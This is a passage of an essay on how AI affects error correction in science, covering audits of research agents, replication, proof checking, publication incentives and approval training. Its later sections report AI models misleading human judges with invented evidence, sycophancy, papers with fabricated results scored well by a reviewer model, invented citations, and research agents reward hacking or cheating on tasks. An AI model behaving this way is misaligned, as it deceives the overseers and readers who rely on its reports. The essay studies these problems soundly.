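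Flaws of these kinds may be rarer in practice than in a test set that is half flawed. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 papers have one. An auditor of this quality with full records would flag about 79 of them and about 140 of the 900 sound papers, so nearly two out of three flags would be false. The flags would still be useful because they would narrow 1,000 papers to about 220 that deserve a closer look. With manuscripts alone, about seven out of eight flags would be false, which is barely better than picking papers at random.

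The audit has other limits. Luo et al. wrote detection rules for each kind of flaw by hand and say their auditor may miss new or deliberately hidden ones. They tested no agents newer than the two from 2025. An author could also edit the logs before submitting them. You et al. describe similar gaming in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2024, where an AI assistant checked authors' answers to the conference checklist. Compliance improved, but authors could get past the assistant by inventing justifications.

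An auditor who has the records may still not look in the right place. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes tests in which researchers corrupted reports of AI-run projects and asked AI auditors to find the changes. In one report, the researchers changed the rate at which a classifier confused two rare classes from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct value appeared in a notebook's output and not in the main results table.

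Some developers therefore build the audit trail into the agent. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. In their own retrospective audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of accepted claims, depending on the task and the kind of link, did not match the evidence they were supposed to rest on. Three comparison systems had higher mismatch rates in every case.

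Records like these could make AI-run research easier to check than human research if venues asked for them. An agent's software can log every command, discarded result and change to the data. Few human laboratories keep records as complete, and their raw data may no longer exist when a critic asks for it years later. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code with any paper by an AI research agent. They acknowledge that such records are bulky and may involve proprietary systems, but their audit suggests that AI could do much of the reading.

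### Rerunning the analysis

Recalculating the spreadsheet behind Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on public debt would have reproduced the published average, including the error in it. To find the error, someone had to read the formula or compute the average again from the country data, and nobody published such a reanalysis for three years. An AI agent with access to the spreadsheet could do either on the day a paper like this is published.

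Several groups have worked on agents for this kind of task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) also deals with social science, and as its title suggests, the agent writes its own code from the paper. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. Writing new code is a more demanding check than rerunning the original program. It exposes steps that the paper fails to describe, and it is less likely to repeat a mistake in the original program.

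*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent, Faraday, trained to replicate research. Faraday directs a coding agent based on GPT-5.5, much as a researcher would. It was trained to reproduce 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science, published between 1990 and 2026. The paper explains that developers have mostly trained agents on well-specified problems, whereas replication requires working out details that the original papers left out. It cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who found that leading agents are good at the engineering in a replication but struggle with much of the science.

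An agent trained to match published figures earns no reward for showing that a figure is wrong, and it has some incentive to keep adjusting its choices until the curves agree. Developers could reduce this risk by including papers known to be wrong in the training set and rewarding the agent for reporting that they are wrong.

A failed replication is also hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers report results that don't hold, and that an agent reproduces 64 of the other 80. It fails on 36 papers, 16 of them because of its own errors. Someone then has to check the failures to find out which papers are unsound, as with the false alarms of a checker that only reads. As agents improve, their own errors should cause a smaller share of the failures, so this limit may be temporary.

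### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, software can remove most of this doubt. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. The result does not depend on how persuasive the accompanying prose is, or on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

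In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models, many with machine-checked proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the company warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. For the results with machine-checked proofs, correctness is close to settled on the day of release. The others have to wait for specialists, and You and colleagues note that checking a major proof by hand can take months of expert work. Releasing hundreds of manuscripts at once could therefore shorten the delay for machine-checked results but lengthen the queue for the rest.

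Proof-checking software confirms only the formal statement, so someone still has to read that statement and its definitions to see whether they match the English sentence in the abstract. Suppose a theorem concerns all numbers with a certain property, but a slip in the formal definition means that no number has it. The theorem is then trivially true and the software accepts the proof, but the proof establishes nothing about the numbers the author had in mind. Reading the statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof.

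### Which errors are cheap to check

Mathematics is unusual because a successful check settles the matter. You et al. point out that even a quick check is effectively slow if it settles little. If an expert takes 300 hours to check a proof and the result is fully decisive, the effective time is 300 hours. If a simulation takes 20 hours but omits much of the real mechanism, so its decisiveness is only 0.05, the effective time is 400 hours. AI greatly reduces the hours but does much less to increase decisiveness, which depends on what evidence exists.

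A study of hospital records might report that patients on a drug had 20% fewer heart attacks over five years. A model can check within minutes whether the 20% follows from the counts in the paper's table, and whether the text, table and abstract agree. With the data and code, an agent can repeat the analysis in hours and see whether the result holds after a reasonable change, such as a different age cut-off. With a log of the project, it might find that the authors tried eight definitions of a heart attack and reported the one that gave the strongest result. Such checks could plausibly expose all these kinds of error within days of publication, although today many take years to surface or never do.

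None of this shows that the drug prevented the heart attacks. Doctors may have prescribed it mainly to healthier patients, and if the hospital did not record what guided their choice, no reanalysis of its records can fully rule that out. A good AI reviewer might raise this possibility, though Litvak found Refine.ink, one of the stronger tools on study design and statistics, among the weakest on causal inference and on whether results generalise. But establishing that the finding is wrong would take a randomised trial, and a trial with the same outcome needs five years of follow-up after recruitment.

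Fieldwork sets a similar limit. If an ecologist reports that a bird population falls after dry winters, a test on new data has to wait for more dry winters. Tests of the long-run effects of a school reform or a tax change likewise have to wait for children to grow up or firms to adjust. AI can help choose which claims to test and analyse the results as they come in. It can also search existing records for a comparable case, which sometimes makes the wait unnecessary. Where no such case exists, the delay lasts about as long as the outcome takes to happen.

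## The case that incentives and volume matter more than the tools

Both arguments so far treat AI tools as the main cause of change, but other researchers doubt that the tools deserve so much attention. Scientists competed for the approval of reviewers, hiring committees and funders long before anyone trained a language model on approval, and few of them built careers on checking other people's results. If these incentives are why wrong findings stand for years, the way developers train their models adds little to the delay, and the number of papers that scientists have reason to submit matters much more. The median wait of about two years for a retraction fits this view, since it comes from papers published before ChatGPT.

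### Selection for publishable results

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) explains how poor methods can spread through a field without anyone cheating. Labs that publish a lot train more students and attract more imitators, who pick up their methods. If hiring committees count papers, the methods that produce more papers spread, whether or not the results are true.

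Methodologists have urged psychologists since 1962 to raise statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011 and found that the average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no upward trend. A typical study would therefore miss a small effect about three times in four. Small studies are cheap, and a lab that runs enough of them will get some positive results by chance.

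Smaldino and McElreath also simulated a population of 100 labs. Each lab puts some effort into rigour, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer studies and fewer false positives:

chance of starting a study in a given step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

false-positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Suppose one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Two labs each have a statistical power of 0.8, but the careful lab has an effort of 75 and the hasty lab an effort of 15. For every 1,000 hypotheses it tests, each lab confirms 80 of the 100 true ones. The careful lab also reports 45 of the 900 false ones as true, and the hasty lab reports 180. As a result, 36% of the careful lab's published findings are false, compared with 69% of the hasty lab's. But the hasty lab starts more studies and gets positive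 results more often, so it publishes about two and a half times as many papers in the same period.

After each step, one lab closes, and the lab with the best record in a random group of ten founds a new lab that inherits its methods with small changes. Over time, effort falls and the share of false findings rises.

Replication did not stop the decline. In one version of the model, the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the original lab's reward for the finding, and even when half of all studies were replications, effort still eventually fell to its minimum. Replication punishes hasty labs on average, but some escape by luck, and those have the best records of all, so they found the new labs. A field could therefore replicate more, expose each error sooner, and still produce more errors.

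Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that they didn't run a full sensitivity analysis, and their result probably depends partly on the rule that only the best of ten labs reproduces. The timescale is also odd, because a lab lives for about 100 steps and the simulations ran for a million, which covers thousands of generations of labs. The power data are flat, so they are better evidence that publication incentives keep poor methods in use than that the incentives make methods steadily worse.

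Novelty had the same advantage before language models. Smaldino and McElreath cite a finding that words such as "innovative" and "groundbreaking" became at least 25 times as frequent in abstracts in the medical database PubMed between 1974 and 2014. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred studies with new findings, and a study of 100 high-impact journals in which only 1% of the studies were replications.

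Citations don't reliably favour sound work either. Three large projects repeated studies from leading journals, and 39% held up in psychology, 61% in economics and 62% among papers from *Nature* and *Science*. *Pandora's Box* summarises a 2021 study in which Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported that scientists had cited the failed findings more often than those that held up. The difference remained after the projects published their results.

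Other work finds a weaker pattern. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, also about psychology, concludes that citations do not predict whether a finding will replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate went with 14% fewer citations on average, a gap that widened over time. This is some self-correction, but the papers still received most of the citations they would otherwise have had.

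The computer scientist Benjamin Recht thinks AI conferences had reduced reviewing to a bureaucratic routine before language models arrived. His *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026) describes how ICML banned some reviewers from using language models, hid marks in the PDFs to catch those who did, and rejected about 500 papers by the offenders. He considers this absurd at a conference that, by his count, received more than 33,000 submissions and will accept a random 20–25% of them. In his view, language models show which parts of reviewing were already mechanical, and each new rule makes the job easier to hand to a machine. He has no measurements to support this opinion, and "random" is an overstatement, because reviewers of the same paper agree weakly but more often than chance would produce.

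### Submissions and reviews at one journal

Even if incentives and volume matter more than the tools, language models might still make things much worse. The best evidence of what happens when they reach a field with strong publication incentives comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, who edit the journal, analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran the abstracts and reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). In a check of about 230 full manuscripts, a high score for the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout the paper.

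Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. The editors describe the earlier period as before ChatGPT, although OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The pandemic had raised submissions by about 20%. Papers with little or no AI writing declined in number as submissions grew, so AI-assisted papers account for all of the growth, and by February 2026 they were the majority.

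The papers with the most AI writing did badly:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected by editors without review | Invited to revise | Readability (standard deviations from average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

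Readability here is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer. Across all submissions, it was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. AI-heavy abstracts contained more jargon, but they hedged less and gave more specifics, such as numbers. Gartenberg and colleagues note that less hedging could be a sign of overconfidence.

People who expect approval-trained tools to lengthen the delay would predict these papers' confident tone, but not that the papers would be harder to read or that experienced editors would turn them away. Cohen points out in *AI is flooding peer review* that much of the text probably came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal's data can't separate one model from another, and newer models may write in ways that editors like better.

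The editors' rejections may also have had little to do with the AI text. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI score and rejection disappeared. Perhaps authors with weaker papers use AI more, in which case AI use mostly identifies papers that would have been rejected anyway, and the tool changes how many of those papers there are.

To test whether career incentives drive the growth, the editors used a list of 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005 to rank business schools. Some schools published much more in those journals afterwards, which suggests that they reward publishing there. The editors matched 48 such schools with 48 that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT came out, each responsive school sent *Organization Science* about 0.1 more papers a month than its match,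 or roughly 58 a year across all 48. All of that increase came from papers with AI scores above 15%. The increase was smaller and less statistically certain without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

This is the most direct evidence for the third view, but it doesn't quite support the strong form. The responsive schools already had stronger incentives before 2022. The tool was what changed, and it had more effect where incentives were stronger. Claudine Gartenberg told reporters the cause was "AI plus publish-or-perish incentives". She and her colleagues also admit that their measure of incentives is noisy, because a school's output can grow after 2005 for other reasons.

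More than 30% of recent reviews also show some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that reviews with high AI scores gave more attention to theory and less to data, where many of the checkable errors are. AI-heavy reviews had no detectable influence on whether editors rejected a paper, so the editors were probably relying on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. This took more labour, and the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to about 60. Some deputies now handle more than 250 papers a year.

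None of these figures measures whether a paper's findings are true, so they can't show whether errors go uncorrected for longer. They do show how editors spend their time, and the hours they spend rejecting weak papers leave them less time to check strong ones.

*Think differently*, a reply from the French business school EDHEC, takes a less gloomy view, arguing that AI is part of the solution and could help end long-standing exclusions. There is little sign of this so far at *Organization Science*, where author teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were rejected without review more often, and using AI did not lower that rate.

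### A trap for authors and reviewers

Gartenberg and colleagues treat the authors' incentives as given. In the model by Liu and colleagues, authors (exploratory or acceptance-oriented) and reviewers (careful, or cheap and going by surface signs) shape each other's incentives. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, and with Liu and colleagues' numbers the choices pay as follows:

| | Acceptance-oriented | Exploratory |
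| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of acceptance under careful review | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Chance of acceptance under cheap review | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Cost of producing the paper | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Author's payoff if all review is careful | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Author's payoff if a quarter of review is cheap | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Author's payoff if all review is cheap | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Authors switch when a quarter of reviews are low-effort, because the two payoffs are equal at that point. Exploratory papers still have a better chance of acceptance there (0.6 against 0.5), but the other kind takes less effort to produce, which cancels out this advantage.

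For reviewers, the attraction of cheap review is the time it saves, which grows with their workload. Acceptance-oriented papers add to the workload, either because there are more of them or because they are harder to check. Against this stands whatever satisfaction or credit a reviewer gets from being right. If x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, the model sets

advantage of cheap review = −0.2 + 0.4x

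which is zero at x = 0.5. Reviewers switch once more than half of the authors have.

People gradually copy whichever choice brings the greater reward. If a field starts below both tipping points, everyone drifts towards exploratory work and careful review. If it starts above both, everyone drifts away from them, and no individual gains by switching back alone, because an author who returns to exploratory work still faces careless reviewers and a reviewer who returns to careful reading still faces too many papers. If it starts above one and below the other, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster. When the two groups adapted at the same rate, 532 of 1,681 starting points across the whole range ended in careful review.

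The two end states accept the same share of submissions, 65%, so a conference could not tell them apart by counting its publications. Liu and colleagues set the scientific value of an accepted exploratory paper at 1 and of an acceptance-oriented one at 0.6, so the average value per submission is 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 in the first state and 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 in the second.

Two measures lead to recovery from any starting mixture of behaviors. The first is to audit more than three quarters of submissions, which keeps low-effort review below the level at which authors switch to acceptance-oriented work, even if every unaudited paper gets such a review. The audits have to come from people or machines outside the existing pool of volunteers, since using the same reviewers would add to their workload. The second is to reward careful reviewing by more than 0.2, the largest advantage low-effort review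 can have, which occurs when every author does acceptance-oriented work. The reward can be temporary. When 80% of authors started out doing acceptance-oriented work and 80% of reviewers started out doing low-effort review, a reward of 0.3 produced a lasting recovery after 43 units of the model's time.

Liu and colleagues made up all these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and the time units don't correspond to months or conference cycles. Other numbers can reverse the ranking. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, the state with low-effort review would yield 0.78 and be the better one. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to the way authors and reviewers reinforce each other, not to automation. People can review by surface signs, and AI tools can be used for careful checking. When they removed the link between authors' choices and reviewers' workload, both starting points they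 tested moved to careful review.

### When tools change the incentives

An AI tool could alter any number in the author's half of the game. With the other numbers fixed, the tipping point for authors is the cost of an acceptance-oriented paper divided by 0.4. Suppose AI halves that cost, from 0.10 to 0.05. Authors now switch when 12.5% of reviewing is cheap, and the audit share that guarantees recovery rises from 75% to 87.5%. If the cost falls to zero, any amount of cheap reviewing tips authors over. In this example, AI moves the field closer to the trap without changing anyone's career incentives.

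But suppose AI also lowers the cost of exploratory work by 0.05. The difference in cost then stays the same, and so does the tipping point. Lowering all research costs by the same amount is therefore harmless in the model. The danger comes from tools that save more effort on pleasing reviewers than on finding something out, and training on approval is one reason to expect such tools. In that case, the first and third explanations describe different parts of the same process.

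Volume has a stronger effect than cost. Liu and colleagues tried a version in which acceptance-oriented authors produce two papers for every exploratory one. Even if all review is careful, they earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, against 0.45 for exploratory work, so auditing every submission wouldn't bring authors back to exploratory work. The total value of accepted work per researcher rises from 0.65 to 0.78 because there are twice as many papers, but the average paper is worth less, and the total leaves out the effort readers spend working out which papers to trust. A field needs that effort to find its errors, and its scarcity also drives the model by You and colleagues.

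Tools can also help on the reviewers' side. The advantage of cursory review depends on how much longer careful review takes. If AI checking cut that extra time by more than half, careful review would benefit reviewers more than cursory review with these numbers, even if every author did acceptance-oriented work. This restates the second argument, that AI checking shortens the delay, in terms of incentives. It holds only if reviewers use the tool to check more thoroughly, not just to finish sooner.

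The speed at which a model can spread a habit also weakens the strong form of the third view, that training on approval adds little. In Smaldino and McElreath's account, a habit that pleases reviewers spreads over years, as one lab's students found labs of their own. A developer who adjusts a model changes the drafts of all its users at once. If the adjustment favours overconfident claims, a field could pick up that habit in months rather than over a generation of students.

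Whether incentives or training matters more is still disputed. If incentives matter more, giving scientists a model trained differently would change little, because they would keep asking for drafts until one pleased the reviewers. If training matters in its own right, an approval-trained model should produce errors that are harder to spot even when its user gains nothing from publishing. The *Organization Science* data can't separate the two effects, because every author had something to gain from acceptance and nobody recorded which model they used.

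## Does training for approval produce persuasive errors?

To test whether training for approval produces persuasive errors, researchers need to measure both how often people accept an output and how often that same output is right. The *Organization Science* data include only acceptance rates. Researchers who want both measurements mostly use tasks with known answers. Nobody's career depends on those tasks, so publication incentives can't explain the results.

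Approval can easily rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and judges accept 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After training, the model still gets 50 right and judges still accept 45 of those, but they now accept 32 of the wrong ones. The number of accepted answers has risen from 65 to 77, and the 12 additional answers are all wrong.

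### Judges with a few minutes

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared small open models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and in the other it wrote programs. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers.

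People approved of more of the models' outputs after training, but the models were not right more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for and were harder to read. Bowkis and colleagues predict the same pattern for research.

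The models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models. The judges also worked much faster than a peer reviewer would, and more time might have closed some of the gap.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

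The approval signal clearly rewarded the wrong behavior here, but the case doesn't tell us much about scientific errors because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no before-and-after error rate. Users also noticed the flattery almost immediately because it was visible in the conversation, whereas a subtle error in an analysis isn't obvious to the reader.

### A writer trained on reviewers' scores

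*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; final version published in 2025) is the most direct test of approval training in science. According to a survey by Wu and colleagues, it trains one model to write papers that another model scores highly.

They first built the reviewer by training a large open model on about 4,200 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR in 2024, together with their human reviews. The model learned to imitate a panel of reviewers and average their scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Its score was typically 0.92 points away from the average of a paper's other reviewers, compared with 1.16 points for a single human reviewer's score.

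Weng and colleagues first trained the writer model on about 12,700 published machine learning papers. They then gave it the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers and had it write three drafts from each list. The reviewer model scored the drafts, and the researchers trained the writer to favour the best of each three over the worst. They sampled new drafts from the improved writer and repeated the process.

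The training rule is a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models. For each draft, take s, the average log-probability per token that the writer itself assigns to the text, multiplied by a constant. The writer is then trained to reduce

loss = −log σ(s_best − s_worst − γ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) and γ is a margin by which the better draft should lead. If the lead exactly equals the margin, the loss is 0.69, and if it exceeds the margin by 2, the loss falls to 0.13. A second term keeps the writer close to ordinary fluent text, and without it the drafts became repetitive and full of errors. The only information about quality that enters the rule is which draft the reviewer model ranked higher.

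No one ran the experiments that the drafts describe. To speed up training, Weng and colleagues had the writer make up its experimental results, and they state this openly. The papers that they scored afterwards also contained invented results. The reviewer model nevertheless scored them between human preprints and accepted conference papers:

| Papers | Average overall score (1–10) | Average soundness (1–4) |
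| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted at conferences | 5.69 | 2.83 |
| CycleResearcher, 12-billion-parameter version | 5.36 | 2.71 |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 2.70 |
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 4.31 | 2.48 |

The soundness scores are more troubling. Despite its coding errors, The AI Scientist did run experiments, yet the reviewer model rated its papers as less sound than papers whose results were made up.

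Without preference training, the writer's drafts averaged 5.12, so the training added only 0.24 points. The model that judged the drafts was the same one whose approval the writer had been trained to get.

Selection had a much larger effect. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 drafts and kept those that the reviewer model scored highest, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the average for accepted papers. Part of any such gain comes from scoring errors, because the highest of 100 noisy scores tends to belong to a paper that the model has overrated. If half the variation in scores between drafts came from the model's errors, on average only half of the 1.66-point gain would be real.

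Three human experts read ten papers selected in this way and gave them an average score of 4.8, with 2.6 for soundness. That average is more than two points lower than the reviewer model gave papers chosen the same way. Human reviewers at ICLR 2024 gave an average of about 5.5 to all submissions and 6.4 to accepted ones, so the experts scored papers with invented results not far below an ordinary submission. The experts were not the conference's reviewers, so the two sets of human scores are only roughly comparable.

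Weng and colleagues knew that the writer might only have learned the quirks of one judge, so they trained a second reviewer model on papers that the first had not seen. It gave the drafts an average score of 5.29. They report a difference of 0.14 between the two reviewers' averages, although the averages they give are only 0.07 apart. They take the similar scores as a sign that the writer has learned "genuine research capabilities".

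The check can't support that conclusion. The second model started from the same base model as the first, learned from reviews at the same conference, and also predicts from the text alone what an ICLR reviewer would think. Agreement between the two is evidence against a narrow form of reward hacking, in which the writer finds a phrase or layout that only the first model scores highly. But a weakness shared by both models, or by the human reviewers they imitate, would produce the same agreement. Both models also showed such a weakness directly when they gave respectable scores to papers that reported experiments nobody had done. Only running those experiments could have shown whether the writer's ideas worked.

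Weng and colleagues built the system from open models released in 2024, which are much weaker than today's. A stronger judge might give such papers lower scores.

### Invented citations

Made-up references are convenient errors to study because they look as good as real ones to anyone who doesn't check them, and researchers can later establish whether the cited work exists. In the preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether models invent citations because their training rewards answers that look well supported.

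The study has 900 questions on case law, academic research and medicine, in three equal groups:

- questions whose answers rest on well-known works
- questions whose answers rest on real but rarely cited works
- questions with no real source, so that any citation offered as the answer must be false

Twelve models answered every question. They came from three open model families (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, and OLMo 2), each saved at four stages of training. The first stage is the base model, trained only to continue text. The second has learned to imitate example answers, the third has had preference training, and the fourth is the finished release. In two of the families, the last stage adds training on checkable outcomes.

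On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the finished ones. The share also rose on the other two kinds of question. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were 10 times as high after the models had learned to imitate example answers, 17 times as high after preference training, and still 17 times as high after training on checkable outcomes. The uncertainty around each of these figures is wide, but the estimates suggest that most of the increase came before preference training, so the overall rise gives critics of approval training less support than it first appears to.

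The base models' low rate also makes them look better than they are, because they seldom cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the finished version.

Naboulsi gets a cleaner comparison by leaving each model as it is and changing only the prompt. The table gives the share of answers with an invented citation when the prompt made no mention of sources and when it asked for at least two citations:

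| | Sources not mentioned | Citations requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models after further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for sources raised the rate of invented citations by 39.5 points in the trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. A third prompt requested a long, thorough answer without mentioning sources, to test whether longer answers just had more room for citations. The trained models invented citations in about 45% of their answers to this prompt, so 28 points of the effect came from being asked for sources.

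The drop in the base models proved fragile when Naboulsi added three more models. One of them, a base version of Qwen2.5, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, as a trained model would. The rise in the trained models held up, and the overall difference was 41.5 points.

The main registered prediction failed. If models invent citations because doing so is rewarded, training should have raised the rate most on obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. With twelve models, the rate rose about as much on those questions as on well-known ones, but the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size it was looking for, so it could have missed one. With fifteen models, that chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

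One experiment bears on whether a reward for approval could in principle produce this behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple judge on surface features of an answer, such as the number and formatting of its citations, but not on whether the cited works exist. The judge preferred the finished model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 52%, close to even. A careless judge of this kind therefore rewards the number of citations, and there is no good evidence that convincing-looking details affect its preference.

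Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Even without exploiting a reward, a model that has learned to follow instructions would produce more citations when asked for them, and some would be false if it couldn't look them up. The measurements also have weaknesses. An AI judge decided which citations were invented. In a check against labels that Naboulsi alone had assigned, about a fifth of the citations the judge flagged were not invented, and it missed about a fifth of those that were.

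The study covers only open models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters. A 2023 comparison of commercial models, cited in the paper, found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, so a newer model can do much better even though developers still train on preferences. Invented references are also among the easiest errors to catch, because software can look them up on the day a paper appears. They are useful here for testing the mechanism, but they are unlikely to be among the errors that go undetected for years.

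### Cheating on research tasks

An AI research agent can produce a persuasive error by reward hacking, without writing a persuasive sentence. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (September 2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens unprompted in 17 language models from ten developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model had one session on each of 38 research tasks, limited to 40 steps or one hour. The instructions told it to reach a pass mark and neither suggested nor forbade cheating. An evaluator then reviewed the full record of each session.

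The models cheated in 30.5% of sessions on open-ended research tasks and in 2.9% of sessions on narrowly specified ones. The narrow tasks required working software, while the open-ended tasks allowed claims that might leave little trace in the code. The difference fits the argument that problems concentrate where checking is hard.

The study by Huang and colleagues is less informative about how often research agents cheat in practice, because the rate depends on the tasks they chose and how easy their scoring was to exploit. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, found no reward hacking by the agents they studied.

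Invalid shortcuts also seem to be more common on harder problems. Naboulsi cites a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues that tested current leading models on science problems and counted correct answers reached by an invalid shortcut, such as working backwards from a guess. A reader who checked only the final answers would miss these shortcuts. The share of such answers was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on medium ones and 37.4% on hard ones. The detection method missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts confirmed, so the true shares are probably higher.

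Neither result shows that training for approval was the cause. Both groups studied finished models, and training only on checkable outcomes might also teach a model to pass tests by any available means.

### Is model prose more confident?

Many versions of the argument assume that approval favours confident claims. AI-heavy abstracts at *Organization Science* did hedge less, but much of that text probably came from older models. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in newer models.

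They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked twelve models to revise each one so that it would hold up under peer review. The models saw the paragraph and a sentence saying where in the paper it came from. Liao and colleagues then counted qualifications that had no basis in the text the model had received, such as a warning that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion when the authors had raised no such doubt. They also tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims. The table shows some of the models, and its first column covers only paragraphs that analyse results:

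| Model | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |

The original paragraphs had 0.04 per 100 words, the same as GPT-4o's revisions. The habit grew across OpenAI's models and was strongest in GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest released model. Models from other developers mostly lacked it, so no general statement that AI makes scientific writing more confident, or less confident, would be true of every model.

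The request mattered as much as the model. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model, including GPT-6 Astra, added more qualifications than the authors had used. Asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph brought most of the qualifications back. Asking the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and asking it to maximise the chance of acceptance had a much weaker one.

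Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students read the full papers and judged how GPT-6 Astra had treated 58 claims when revising for reviewers' concerns. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Every change to a claim that both students considered overstated or contradicted by the paper was warranted. These changes made the papers more accurate, so writing for reviewers does not always lead away from the truth. The added qualifications were less useful. The students examined 60 of them from three models, and both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

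On a ten-point scale, AI reviewers scored the cautious versions, which GPT-6 Astra had revised to address reviewers' concerns, 1.22 points higher overall and 1.84 points higher for soundness than its polished versions. Because the two versions also differed in other ways, Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the unsupported qualifications from revisions by four models. Overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points and soundness scores by 1.12. Some of the drop may come from losing text, since scores fell more where the deletions were longer. Even so, the AI reviewers seem to have rewarded caveats that a careful reader would mostly find redundant.

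Four doctoral students read GPT-6 Astra's two versions. They found the cautious one harder to read and rated the authors' apparent certainty at 3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the polished version. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both. The sample is very small, and the paragraphs come from one field.

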